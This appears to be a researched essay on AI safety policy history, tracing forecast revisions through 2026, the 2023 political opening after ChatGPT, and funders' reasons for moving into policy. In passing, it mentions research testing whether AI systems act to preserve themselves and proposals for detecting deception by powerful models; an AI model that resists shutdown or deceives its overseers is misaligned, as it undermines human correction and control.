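During 2025 some of the people with the shortest timelines lengthened them. In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027. By early 2026 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected full automation of coding around 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

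OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 had a similar effect elsewhere. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), an AI safety researcher inferred that OpenAI was getting little from larger base models. Assuming that the length of task AI could handle kept doubling every 170 days, he calculated that AI would take four more years to reach 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks. He thought automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially at about that level.

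These revisions were much smaller than those of 2022. Someone who moved their forecast from 2028 to 2030 still expected transformative AI within a few years, so timelines in this group stayed short while many governments lost interest.

In 2026 forecasters began to find that they had been too cautious. In mid-January Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises an earlier expectation that progress would slow a little in 2026, and predicts that it will be faster than in 2025. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

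On 24 October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, assessed the previous 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September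 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd noted that most forecasters, himself included, had correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment so far. Epoch AI also found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 benchmarks were mostly accurate. For FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The largest errors in Todd's comparison concern 2026, when progress sped up. Underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean predicting transformative AI too late, because its arrival depends on much besides test scores.

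In spring 2026, outside experts still gave dates for AGI that were decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel gave in April and May. Assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The demanding definition of AGI required one commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Over the previous nine months, experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, while the public's had barely changed.

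By November the AI Futures Project's forecast timelines were about as short as those in its original scenario. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speedup by November below 4 percent.

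All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They defined this milestone as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

Metaculus users changed their forecasts less. Their median for the harder AGI question was 8 November 2030 in one reading from 2026, and 15 April 2030 after the post by Lifland and colleagues appeared. Nextgov, a news site for American federal officials, also covered the shorter forecasts. On 19 November, its article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

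## How the political opening of 2023 came about

The political opening of 2023 began with a product launch in which safety organizations had no part. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) described the chatbot as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with the same methods, and said the underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year. So the technology was most of a year old, and what was new to most people was a free website where they could talk to it. This helps explain why forecasts moved before politics did, since Metaculus users had seen much of the evidence by the summer of 2022 and senators had probably seen none of it before December.

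### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

Safety organizations made their first big public move almost four months later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if that couldn't happen quickly. It also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. No company paused, and signing didn't get anyone a meeting with a minister, but the letter probably made the institute better known just as legislators were looking for people to consult. In April the institute published policy recommendations to accompany the letter.

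On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. The official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists three witnesses: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and longtime critic of current AI methods. No safety organization testified, but the printed record includes a memorandum of about three pages from the Future of Life Institute. It also includes a report of more than 1,200 pages from another nonprofit, the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

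The senators' reasons for holding the hearing had little to do with AI safety organizations. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet come to wide public attention. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened with a clone of his voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT. He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud among AI's harms, and called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare. He wanted Congress to act early because it had failed to do so on social media. Several senators at the hearing, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

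The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement two weeks later, on 30 May. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). In a preamble, the organizers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion" (quoted in DW, 2023, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*). The statement gave safety organizations a credential they had lacked, because even an unknown advocate could now tell officials that the heads of three leading AI companies shared their concern.

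Governments soon began to act. In June, Rishi Sunak and President Biden agreed that Britain would host an international summit on AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test the security of their systems before release and share information about managing risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) adds that independent experts would do part of the testing, focusing on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Safety organizations able to test models therefore had a possible role, although companies could presumably choose other testers.

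Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Among many other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. Some officials now had the job of collecting information about these models, so safety organizations had people in government to send technical advice to.

Safety organizations gained their most direct access at the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November. The summit had only about 100 places, shared among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of attendees, includes the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for testing AI models. Groups better known for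 work on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, are also listed. The Future of Life Institute had submitted a memorandum to a Senate subcommittee less than six months earlier. Twenty-eight governments signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, according to a government statement published by the UK Parliament.

The UK Government, which hosted the summit, had also adopted much of these organizations' language. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that companies might soon release models many times more powerful than existing ones, that urgent action on safety was necessary and that humanity stood at a "crossroads". None of the three senators who gave opening statements in May had described AI in those terms.

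### What people were paying attention to

The available measures of political attention are crude. On 25 July the Senate Judiciary Committee held its fifth AI hearing of the year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). By September Blumenthal and Hawley had announced a framework for legislation. In his opening statement at a hearing on AI legislation, Blumenthal spoke of "a deep appetite, indeed a hunger" for rules (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). The witnesses were the president of Microsoft, the chief scientist of Nvidia and a law professor. The number of hearings is better evidence that senators were curious about AI than that a policy window, in Kingdon's sense, had opened.

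Polls add a little evidence. In its press release for the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The statement can't have caused that result, because the poll came first. But one poll can't show how much opinion had changed since ChatGPT's release. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that a pause polled well after the March letter. But when she began organizing the campaign group PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible politically. They accepted that the public saw the danger but thought people didn't consider the issue very important.

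In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and judged 74 to be really about it. Three academics divided these 74 among themselves and classified each by its central argument. Eleven concerned long-term risk (hypothetical or existential dangers), 31 concerned short-term risk (concrete problems in the present), and 32 had no central argument about risk. More articles appeared after ChatGPT, with a large increase in those about short-term risk and a smaller one in those about long-term risk.

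Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, but none about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of the eleven articles on that subject, and one mathematician wrote four articles. None of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. Swedish politicians didn't raise the subject in the opinion pages even though Sweden had well-known advocates on it, including the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter. This suggests that ChatGPT could increase attention to AI without making politicians talk about extinction.

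The sample is small, however, and the researchers don't seem to have checked one another's classifications. In the published breakdown by type of author, only the counts for academics add up to the stated total. The counts for politicians, for example, add up to 12 articles rather than 14. Opinion articles are also an imperfect guide to what politicians discuss in private.

Bruinsma and colleagues also summarize earlier research on news coverage, mostly American, from about 2010 to 2021. Of the articles centered on AI, 47 percent explicitly addressed risks such as surveillance, disinformation and biased data, but mentions of risk had declined by the end of that period. The press, at least, doesn't seem to have grown steadily more worried in the years before ChatGPT.

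Not all of the new attention favored caution. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyzed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. After ChatGPT, the executives' positions became more polarized, and they generally expressed more faith in technology as the best answer to social problems.

### Fifty meetings in Congress

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash had with congressional staff in May and June 2023. In November 2022, Akash had urged alignment researchers to work on buying time, but he had thought little about governments. In March 2023 he began working on AI governance projects at the Center for AI Safety. One project was to help answer a request from the NTIA, a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, for comments on AI accountability.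 While working out how a licensing system for advanced AI might operate, he began to wonder what actual policymakers would think of it.

He asked between 10 and 20 people in AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never talked to congressional staff, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. He went anyway and sent a mass email to staff who handled technology policy. So many replied that he doubted he could have arranged as many meetings on any other subject.

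Akash had expected them to dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction, but many found it plausible that AI could threaten global security, and some were already worried. Most were busy and badly wanted someone to explain AI to them, starting with what a large language model was. They often asked whether he had draft legislation, which he didn't.

Only about 10 percent of the offices were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Akash counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill forward. They accounted for 6 to 8 percent of his meetings. Many of the others were glad that someone was working on the problem but didn't intend to work on it themselves.

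Akash was judging his own meetings, and he warned that staffers are supposed to be polite to visitors. Those who answered his email were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored it. He also usually presented loss of control as one of several dangers, so the friendly reception is weaker evidence that staffers took that risk seriously. Still, some staffers went beyond politeness by introducing him to colleagues or sending him work that their offices were drafting.

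His account also suggests that private lobbying by the field did little to make congressional staff receptive, since hardly anyone he consulted in AI governance had spoken to them. The pause letter may have helped, since it appeared before his meetings. But many of the people he met needed the basics explained, so they probably hadn't been following the field's arguments closely.

### Whether the field made its own opening

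Safety organizations created two of the year's main events, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Akash helped draft the statement. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety persuaded major industry figures to express their concerns publicly. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session, one employee wrote that people there had been excited about the statement and had spent a good deal of time finding more signatories. The employee had joined in June, after the statement was published, so was presumably relying on colleagues' accounts.

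The field also had some influence on government decisions. Open Philanthropy credited its grantees with contributing to the Bletchley summit and the executive order, and Leicht traced the summit to Sunak's meetings with safety advocates. Open Philanthropy has an incentive to emphasize its grantees' influence, but the British government's choice of subject and language makes the claim about the summit easy to believe.

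Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) makes the opposing argument. He thought the timing of the year's events strongly suggested that impressive language models had prompted them, rather than any special push from effective altruists, whose movement supplied much of the field's money and staff. He expected governments to regulate AI as it grew more powerful, much as they had regulated earlier technologies. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Since some regulation was likely whatever advocates did, he thought they should concentrate on making it well designed.

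Barnett's evidence included the pause letter and the extinction statement, but safety organizations wrote both, so they can't show how society would have reacted without the field. The timing is also less informative than he suggested, because the same language models that alarmed politicians gave safety organizations a reason to publish. The Senate hearing in May is better evidence for his view. The senators attributed their interest to ChatGPT and to their regrets about social media, and most of the harms Blumenthal listed had not been priorities for safety organizations.

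According to Barnett, many people in the field had assumed that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. He cited a 2017 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable to act. The reactions of 2023 gave these people reason to change their minds. This supports the opportunity explanation regardless of who caused the opening, though it doesn't show what funders concluded.

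### China as a comparison

Readers who replied to Barnett disagreed about how much credit the field deserved. One objected that the new policies had taken a huge amount of work, much of it by people in AI safety. Another suggested looking at China, where fewer people worried about extinction from AI and the organizations that did had less influence. If China regulated AI anyway, governments elsewhere might have done so without the field's help.

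China was regulating AI months before ChatGPT. It published draft rules on deepfakes in January 2022, and its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect that March. In 2023 it adopted rules on generative AI, which cover training data and the testing of model outputs. The same reader pointed out that the European Union had also drafted its AI Act before worries about extinction became widespread. Governments evidently didn't need AI safety organizations to persuade them to regulate AI.

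But the rules differed in content. Another participant noted that the Chinese testing standard defined misbehavior very differently from how AI safety researchers did, and did not focus on catastrophic risks. The reader who proposed the comparison also thought that concern about extinction had clearly influenced key provisions of Biden's executive order. Without it, the order might have looked more like the administration's earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covered issues such as discrimination and privacy. On this view, the field had more influence over which risks the American government tried to control than over whether it acted.

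China's example alone can't settle the matter. The Chinese government controls online content far more closely than the American government does, so it might well have regulated chatbots early anyway. Some Chinese documents had also mentioned catastrophic risk. In the same exchange, someone quoted a 2018 Chinese standards paper that called for regulating AI systems that might threaten humans, and a 2019 paper that raised the possibility of algorithms improving themselves. The comparison is still evidence against the strongest claim for the field's influence, that governments would have left AI alone if safety organizations hadn't campaigned.

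### Levin's objection to the window metaphor

Safety organizations' advocacy could also make politics less open to their ideas. Trevor Levin, who helps Open Philanthropy decide on AI governance grants, writes in a personal capacity that he thinks some advocates rely too heavily on the idea of an Overton window, the range of proposals considered acceptable. They expect a radical proposal to widen that range and make moderate proposals look reasonable. Levin objects that it can also narrow the range by making the advocate, their allies and their other ideas look unreasonable.

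The Overton window can get smaller as well as larger, but Levin complains that the metaphor makes people forget this, since nobody who tries to open a real window closes it by accident. He prefers the images of a "ratchet", in which each small success makes the next request smaller, and "poisoning the well", in which one bad proposal discredits those that follow. Policymakers have little time to study each idea, so they rely on signs of credibility and consensus. In his experience, the more effective people in Washington usually look for small gains that are worth having in themselves.

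Levin admitted that he didn't know of much systematic evidence for either side. In reply, one reader cited research on anchoring, the tendency for a first number or offer to influence later judgments, and on the "radical flank effect", in which radical activists increase support for moderate demands. The reader acknowledged that some studies had contrary findings.

Akash disagreed. He had asked perhaps 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and none had complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen, for example because a particular committee had to approve it. He thought advocates did more harm by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they wanted. Levin replied that these problems are related, because radical proposals need better explanations and are often harder to carry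 out. For instance, a new agency to license training runs would be outside Washington's Overton window and very complicated to set up.

Akash and Levin agreed that the extinction statement had helped. It was alarming but didn't call for a particular action, so a politician could endorse the concern without supporting a controversial policy. They disagreed about Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, in which he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Akash thought the article had done good overall. Levin regularly heard people in Washington cite "bombing datacenters" as an example of an extreme idea, and often as evidence that people worried about AI didn't understand politics. He wasn't sure whether the pause letter had helped or hurt.

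## What funders said about their reasons

Philanthropists paid for much of the move into policy, so the reasons of a few funders matter more than those of most advocates. In a March 2024 review of the previous year, Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, treated the political opening and the pace of AI progress as separate considerations, which few funders have done so clearly.

### Berger's review of 2023

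The review explains a decision about how to divide money between global health and wellbeing and a second portfolio, global catastrophic risks. The second portfolio mainly covers risks from AI and pandemics, and includes recruiting people to work on them. At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began working out internally what split to recommend to its main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz. It concluded that the case for spending more on reducing catastrophic risks had become stronger, and it aimed to roughly double that spending over the next few years if it could find good enough grants.

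Open Philanthropy chooses causes by their importance, tractability (how much a grant could achieve) and neglectedness (how little attention others give them). Berger considered all three for AI. Under tractability he gave the opportunity explanation, citing a "raft of legislation", high-level international meetings and new AI Safety Institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, and writing that the Overton window had widened significantly. Under importance he wrote that AI breakthroughs had surprised him more than some colleagues, who had already thought them very likely. He had come to expect "more transformative outcomes from AI" and therefore cared more about avoiding bad ones. AI risk was now common in the news, but neglectedness had changed less than that coverage suggested because few other philanthropists were funding work on it.

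Berger's change of mind about AI's importance may mean that he came to expect larger effects, not earlier ones. Elsewhere in the review, he wrote of a vast impact "over the next few decades". The colleagues who had expected the breakthroughs may well have had shorter timelines than his, but by his account they held those views before 2023, so those views can't explain why Open Philanthropy would do more about AI that year than the year before. He also wrote that the degree of public interest had surprised the organization, while the underlying technology had not. If so, the change for most of its AI staff was political.

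Several of the strongest items on Berger's list came too late to have influenced the decision, and are better read as later support for it. When the process began, ChatGPT was a few weeks old and governments had announced neither the summit nor the institutes. The process had probably finished by about September 2023, before the executive order and the Bletchley summit, because in March Open Philanthropy postponed a decision about lead poisoning until the process was over, and made that decision six months later. By then Berger and his colleagues had seen the Senate hearings and the response to the extinction statement, so they had some evidence of political interest.

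The decision was also about how to divide funding between catastrophic risks and global health, and Berger didn't compare AI policy with technical AI research. A higher estimate of AI's importance is a reason to fund both kinds of AI work, so any tilt toward policy in Open Philanthropy's AI grants probably came from judgments about tractability.

Berger called Open Philanthropy's 2023 expansion "more about staffing than funding" and wrote that grants for catastrophic risks hadn't increased much yet. Those grants had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff running the programs only doubled. As a result, Open Philanthropy didn't have enough people to pursue the opportunities that appeared as AI risk became prominent, and Berger thought he had hired too slowly. The sevenfold growth came almost entirely before ChatGPT, so the political opening of 2023 can't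 have caused it. But the figure includes pandemic grants from the Covid-19 years, so it doesn't show how fast spending on AI policy was rising.

### Four statements from 2023

In February 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then Berger's co-chief executive, announced that he would take about three months away, possibly longer, to explore working directly on AI safety. His first reason was that transformative AI might arrive within the decade. He didn't think this was more than 50 percent likely, but it was too likely for his comfort.

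That is a statement about timelines, though not necessarily about shorter ones. In 2016 he put the chance at 10 percent or more within twenty years. Someone could hold both views without having changed their mind, since the 2016 estimate sets only a minimum and the other only a maximum. He also had a personal reason, having always wanted to help build several organizations instead of running one indefinitely. He and his colleagues had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him, and had been preparing this particular step for over a year, since before ChatGPT.

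Karnofsky planned to start with safety standards, which were written expectations that AI companies would not build or release systems that proved too dangerous in systematic tests. Companies would enforce the standards on themselves at first, and governments might do so later. About three months before the Senate hearing, he cited strong interest from some AI companies and didn't mention any from politicians, so the receptive audience in his case was in industry. He never returned to running Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* announced that at Carnegie, a foreign-policy think tank, he would continue his previous year or so of work on dangerous AI capabilities, early warning signs and protective measures.

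One reader of Karnofsky's announcement asked whether Open Philanthropy might now give less to existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival), since Berger was thought to care more about global health. Moskovitz replied that he expected an increase. He thought they were underfunding these risks, partly because the FTX Future Fund was gone and partly because he had moved toward shorter AI timelines over about the past five years. He added that they hadn't spent their full notional budget the year before, but he didn't mention politics.

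Moskovitz's explanation is some of the best evidence for the timeline explanation, because he supplies the money. But he was explaining total spending on existential risks, and he didn't say that shorter timelines favored policy over research. His change of mind also took five years, so it began in about 2018. Such a gradual shift fits the steep growth in grants from 2019 to 2022 better than it fits a sudden move into policy afterwards.

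Muehlhauser (2023) gave a reason closer to the opportunity explanation in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, published in April. He wrote that he was sharing his ideas because many people had been asking for them after the recent advances in AI and the discussion that followed. The ideas included licenses for developing the most powerful models, tracking of advanced chips, safety tests partly run by independent auditors, and off switches for large computing clusters. He wrote that some were more politically feasible than others, but that the political landscape "sometimes shifts rapidly and unexpectedly".

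Muehlhauser also described a change that is separate from both explanations. About two years earlier, he had written that it was difficult to know which policy goals would clearly improve the outcome. A funder with that uncertainty has little reason to pay for lobbying, even if it expects transformative AI soon and ministers are receptive. By April 2023, he had twelve tentative policy ideas. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had begun to develop, although to his knowledge nobody had worked out any of the ideas in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately.

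In a footnote relevant to timelines, Muehlhauser said he thought it was more important to create the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which he placed in the future, than to slow it immediately. He had given less attention to rules whose only benefit was delay. Someone convinced that the dangerous period had already begun would probably have given priority to slowing AI immediately.

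*Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (29 September 2023) gives two reasons why the funder's grantmaking had become more important. Less money was available in the near term for work on catastrophic risks, and there were more opportunities "following the global boom of interest in AI risk". Open Philanthropy's teams had turned down promising projects because they lacked time to investigate them. Three of the eight areas in which new staff would make grants concern AI governance, including advocacy on American AI policy. The post doesn't give shorter timelines as a reason for hiring.

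### The collapse of FTX

Moskovitz and the hiring post both mentioned lost money, which is a third possible explanation, besides shorter timelines and a political opening. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through his FTX Future Fund. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and its fraud came to light. Either event could have caused a funder to change its behavior in early 2023.

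Berger explained the effect by diminishing returns. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns to grants are logarithmic, so the total good a field does with *F* dollars is proportional to the logarithm of *F*, and one more dollar adds an amount proportional to 1/*F*. If *F* falls by half, the next dollar does twice as much good, because it pays for a better project that would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give away tens of billions of dollars, which Berger called very wrong in hindsight. The fund's collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future spending on catastrophic risks by more than half, so the value of the next grant more than doubled. By this reasoning, the value would have risen as much without shorter timelines or a political opening.

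This is a good explanation of why Open Philanthropy wanted to give more to AI risk, but it doesn't explain a tilt toward policy. Suppose funders had expected to spend $600 million on AI research and $200 million on AI policy, and the collapse halved both. One more dollar would do twice as much good in either, so whichever was the better use of money before would remain so. The balance would shift toward policy only if the Future Fund had been going to pay for a larger share of policy work than of research. If research fell to $350 million and policy to $50 million, for example, an extra dollar would become about 1.7 times as valuable in research and four times as valuable in policy. Berger didn't suggest that the losses were that uneven.

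FTX's collapse also can't explain growth in the field as a whole, since it removed money. Open Philanthropy could replace at most some of that money, and its own available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. By March 2024 they had recovered about half of the loss. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments, with exceptions for urgent grants that seemed especially good.

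*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023), published on 30 January 2023, explained how Open Philanthropy had set a new standard for grants. ("Longtermist" was its label for the catastrophic-risk programs, after the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly.) Staff ranked nearly all of the previous 18 months' grants, and Karnofsky then estimated that about 55 percent of the money would have met the new standard. He still expected total spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. The higher standard and the larger number of good applicants roughly offset each other, which fits Berger's later remark that the money had hardly grown in 2023.

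Karnofsky's budget is also evidence against the timeline explanation. He based it on how much annual spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. If investments return 5 percent a year after inflation, spending about 8 percent of the initial capital each year exhausts it in 20 years, while spending a little under 5 percent never does. He wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which implies that it was about 4 percent, a rate at which the money would never run out.

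An organization that expected transformative AI within ten years would have had little reason to keep most of its capital for the 2040s. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and expected spending to rise as more good projects appeared. He may have thought there weren't yet enough of them to absorb the money. Even so, two months after ChatGPT, the field's largest funder was not budgeting as if timelines had suddenly shortened.

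### Other funders

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that supports individuals and new projects, had a different reason for staying out of policy. In August 2022, weeatquince complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund invited policy applications but almost never approved them. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, replied that projects involving policymakers could do real harm. They might promote bad policies, make the issue partisan, or give officials the impression that people who worry about the long-term future are unrealistic and unpleasant to work with. A poor project might also occupy a position that a better one would need later.

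A funder with these worries wouldn't pay for more lobbying just because it expected advanced AI sooner. A political opening could reduce some of the worries, since officials who already take AI risk seriously are less likely to find safety advocates absurd. It could also make them worse by giving a clumsy advocate a larger audience.

Open Philanthropy was less reluctant. In early 2023, weeatquince, commenting on Karnofsky's post, wrote that none of Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams seemed ever to have funded policy work outside the United States. Another commenter, David Manheim, replied that there was a lot of policy work but people didn't recognize it as such. He named GovAI and two Washington think tanks among Open Philanthropy's AI grantees. These were mostly research organizations, which fits the opportunity explanation, under which we would expect preparatory work before an opening.

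Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where independent assessors recommend grants. In a comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, he wrote that the "top priority should be to (quickly!) slow down the extinction race", which would leave time for more deliberate measures. This is the version of the timeline explanation in which policy work buys time, and no other major funder stated it so bluntly. His published priorities included liability laws, certification of data centers and a global off switch for AI.

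His grants followed these priorities only loosely. According to a reader's ranking under Tallinn's overview (2024), his largest gifts in 2023 were $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems; about $1.8 million to a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities; and about $1.7 million to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. None of the three is a lobbying group, though governments became interested in tests of dangerous abilities. His grants differed from his priorities partly because the fund's assessors can recommend grants outside them.

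Tallinn's giving may also rise when AI companies do well. He has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so an AI boom would increase his donations even if his timeline and his view of politicians stayed the same. His grants through the fund rose from about $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. When a reader asked why the fund's assessors still couldn't make every grant they wanted, Tallinn cited cryptocurrency prices and how much of his wealth he could readily turn into cash.

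In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated a very large amount of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. The donation helps explain how the institute could expand its policy work without waiting for Open Philanthropy. But it came well before ChatGPT, so it doesn't explain why the institute published the pause letter in March 2023 rather than a year earlier.

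### After governments lost interest

If policy grants were attractive because of the political opening, they should have looked less attractive once it began to close. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks, and the Senate's forums had produced no meaningful legislation. Berger called progress on policy "disappointing" and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and provoked some of the opposition.

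Technical research, by contrast, was becoming more productive. Models had become capable enough for researchers to test long-standing predictions, for example that AI systems would act to preserve themselves. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to respond. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

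By Berger's account, timelines had apparently shortened again, and Open Philanthropy responded by putting more money into research. This fits poorly with the version of the timeline explanation in which researchers are too slow to finish in time. Faster AI progress had made research more likely to succeed, at least in the short run, while policy had become less likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy stayed involved in policy, though. Its governance team issued its first open call for proposals in 2024, and the organization later hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

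By autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving was explicitly citing shorter timelines as a reason to spend more. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written by the head of those programs, reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The first reason given for hurrying is that many experts, and the writer, now expect transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years. The second is that other donors may soon give much more money, so organizations should grow in time to use it well. Political receptiveness is not among the reasons given. But these totals are for technical safety, security and field-building, so the largest expansion that a funder has publicly linked to shorter timelines was not mainly an expansion of policy work.

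### Reasons written for the public

All of these statements were meant for an audience. The hiring post was meant to attract applicants, and Moskovitz was reassuring people who feared a cut in funding. Berger was writing while journalists asked whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy. He planned to hire a new head of communications, and he regretted not objecting to a grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, because critics could mock it as a castle for effective altruists. The economist Tyler Cowen had criticized Muehlhauser's list because he thought one of its proposals, for security features on chips, amounted to a "complete surveillance society" and would damage effective altruism's reputation.

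This kind of scrutiny could have distorted Berger's stated reasons in either direction. Forecasting that AI would soon transform the world might have made him sound eccentric, which gave him a reason to emphasize laws and summits that anyone could look up. But a funder that journalists suspect of steering policy also has a reason not to publicize that it saw a political opening and spent money to use it.

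His later letter makes it less likely that he was hiding a short timeline in 2024. He wrote it for Coefficient Giving in March 2026 and admitted that he had at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He also said that each year he had half expected progress to slow, and that people with short timelines had been much more accurate than he was. These admissions are more credible because an executive gains little by inventing a record of poor forecasts.

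Moskovitz's staff did not necessarily share his views. Open Philanthropy introduced a collection of its employees' writings on AI by noting that it had no "institutional view" on the subject. Moskovitz could have wanted to spend more because his timeline had shortened, while a program officer recommended a particular policy grant because congressional offices were asking for help. Both reasons would then explain the same grant, but a review by the chief executive might record only one.

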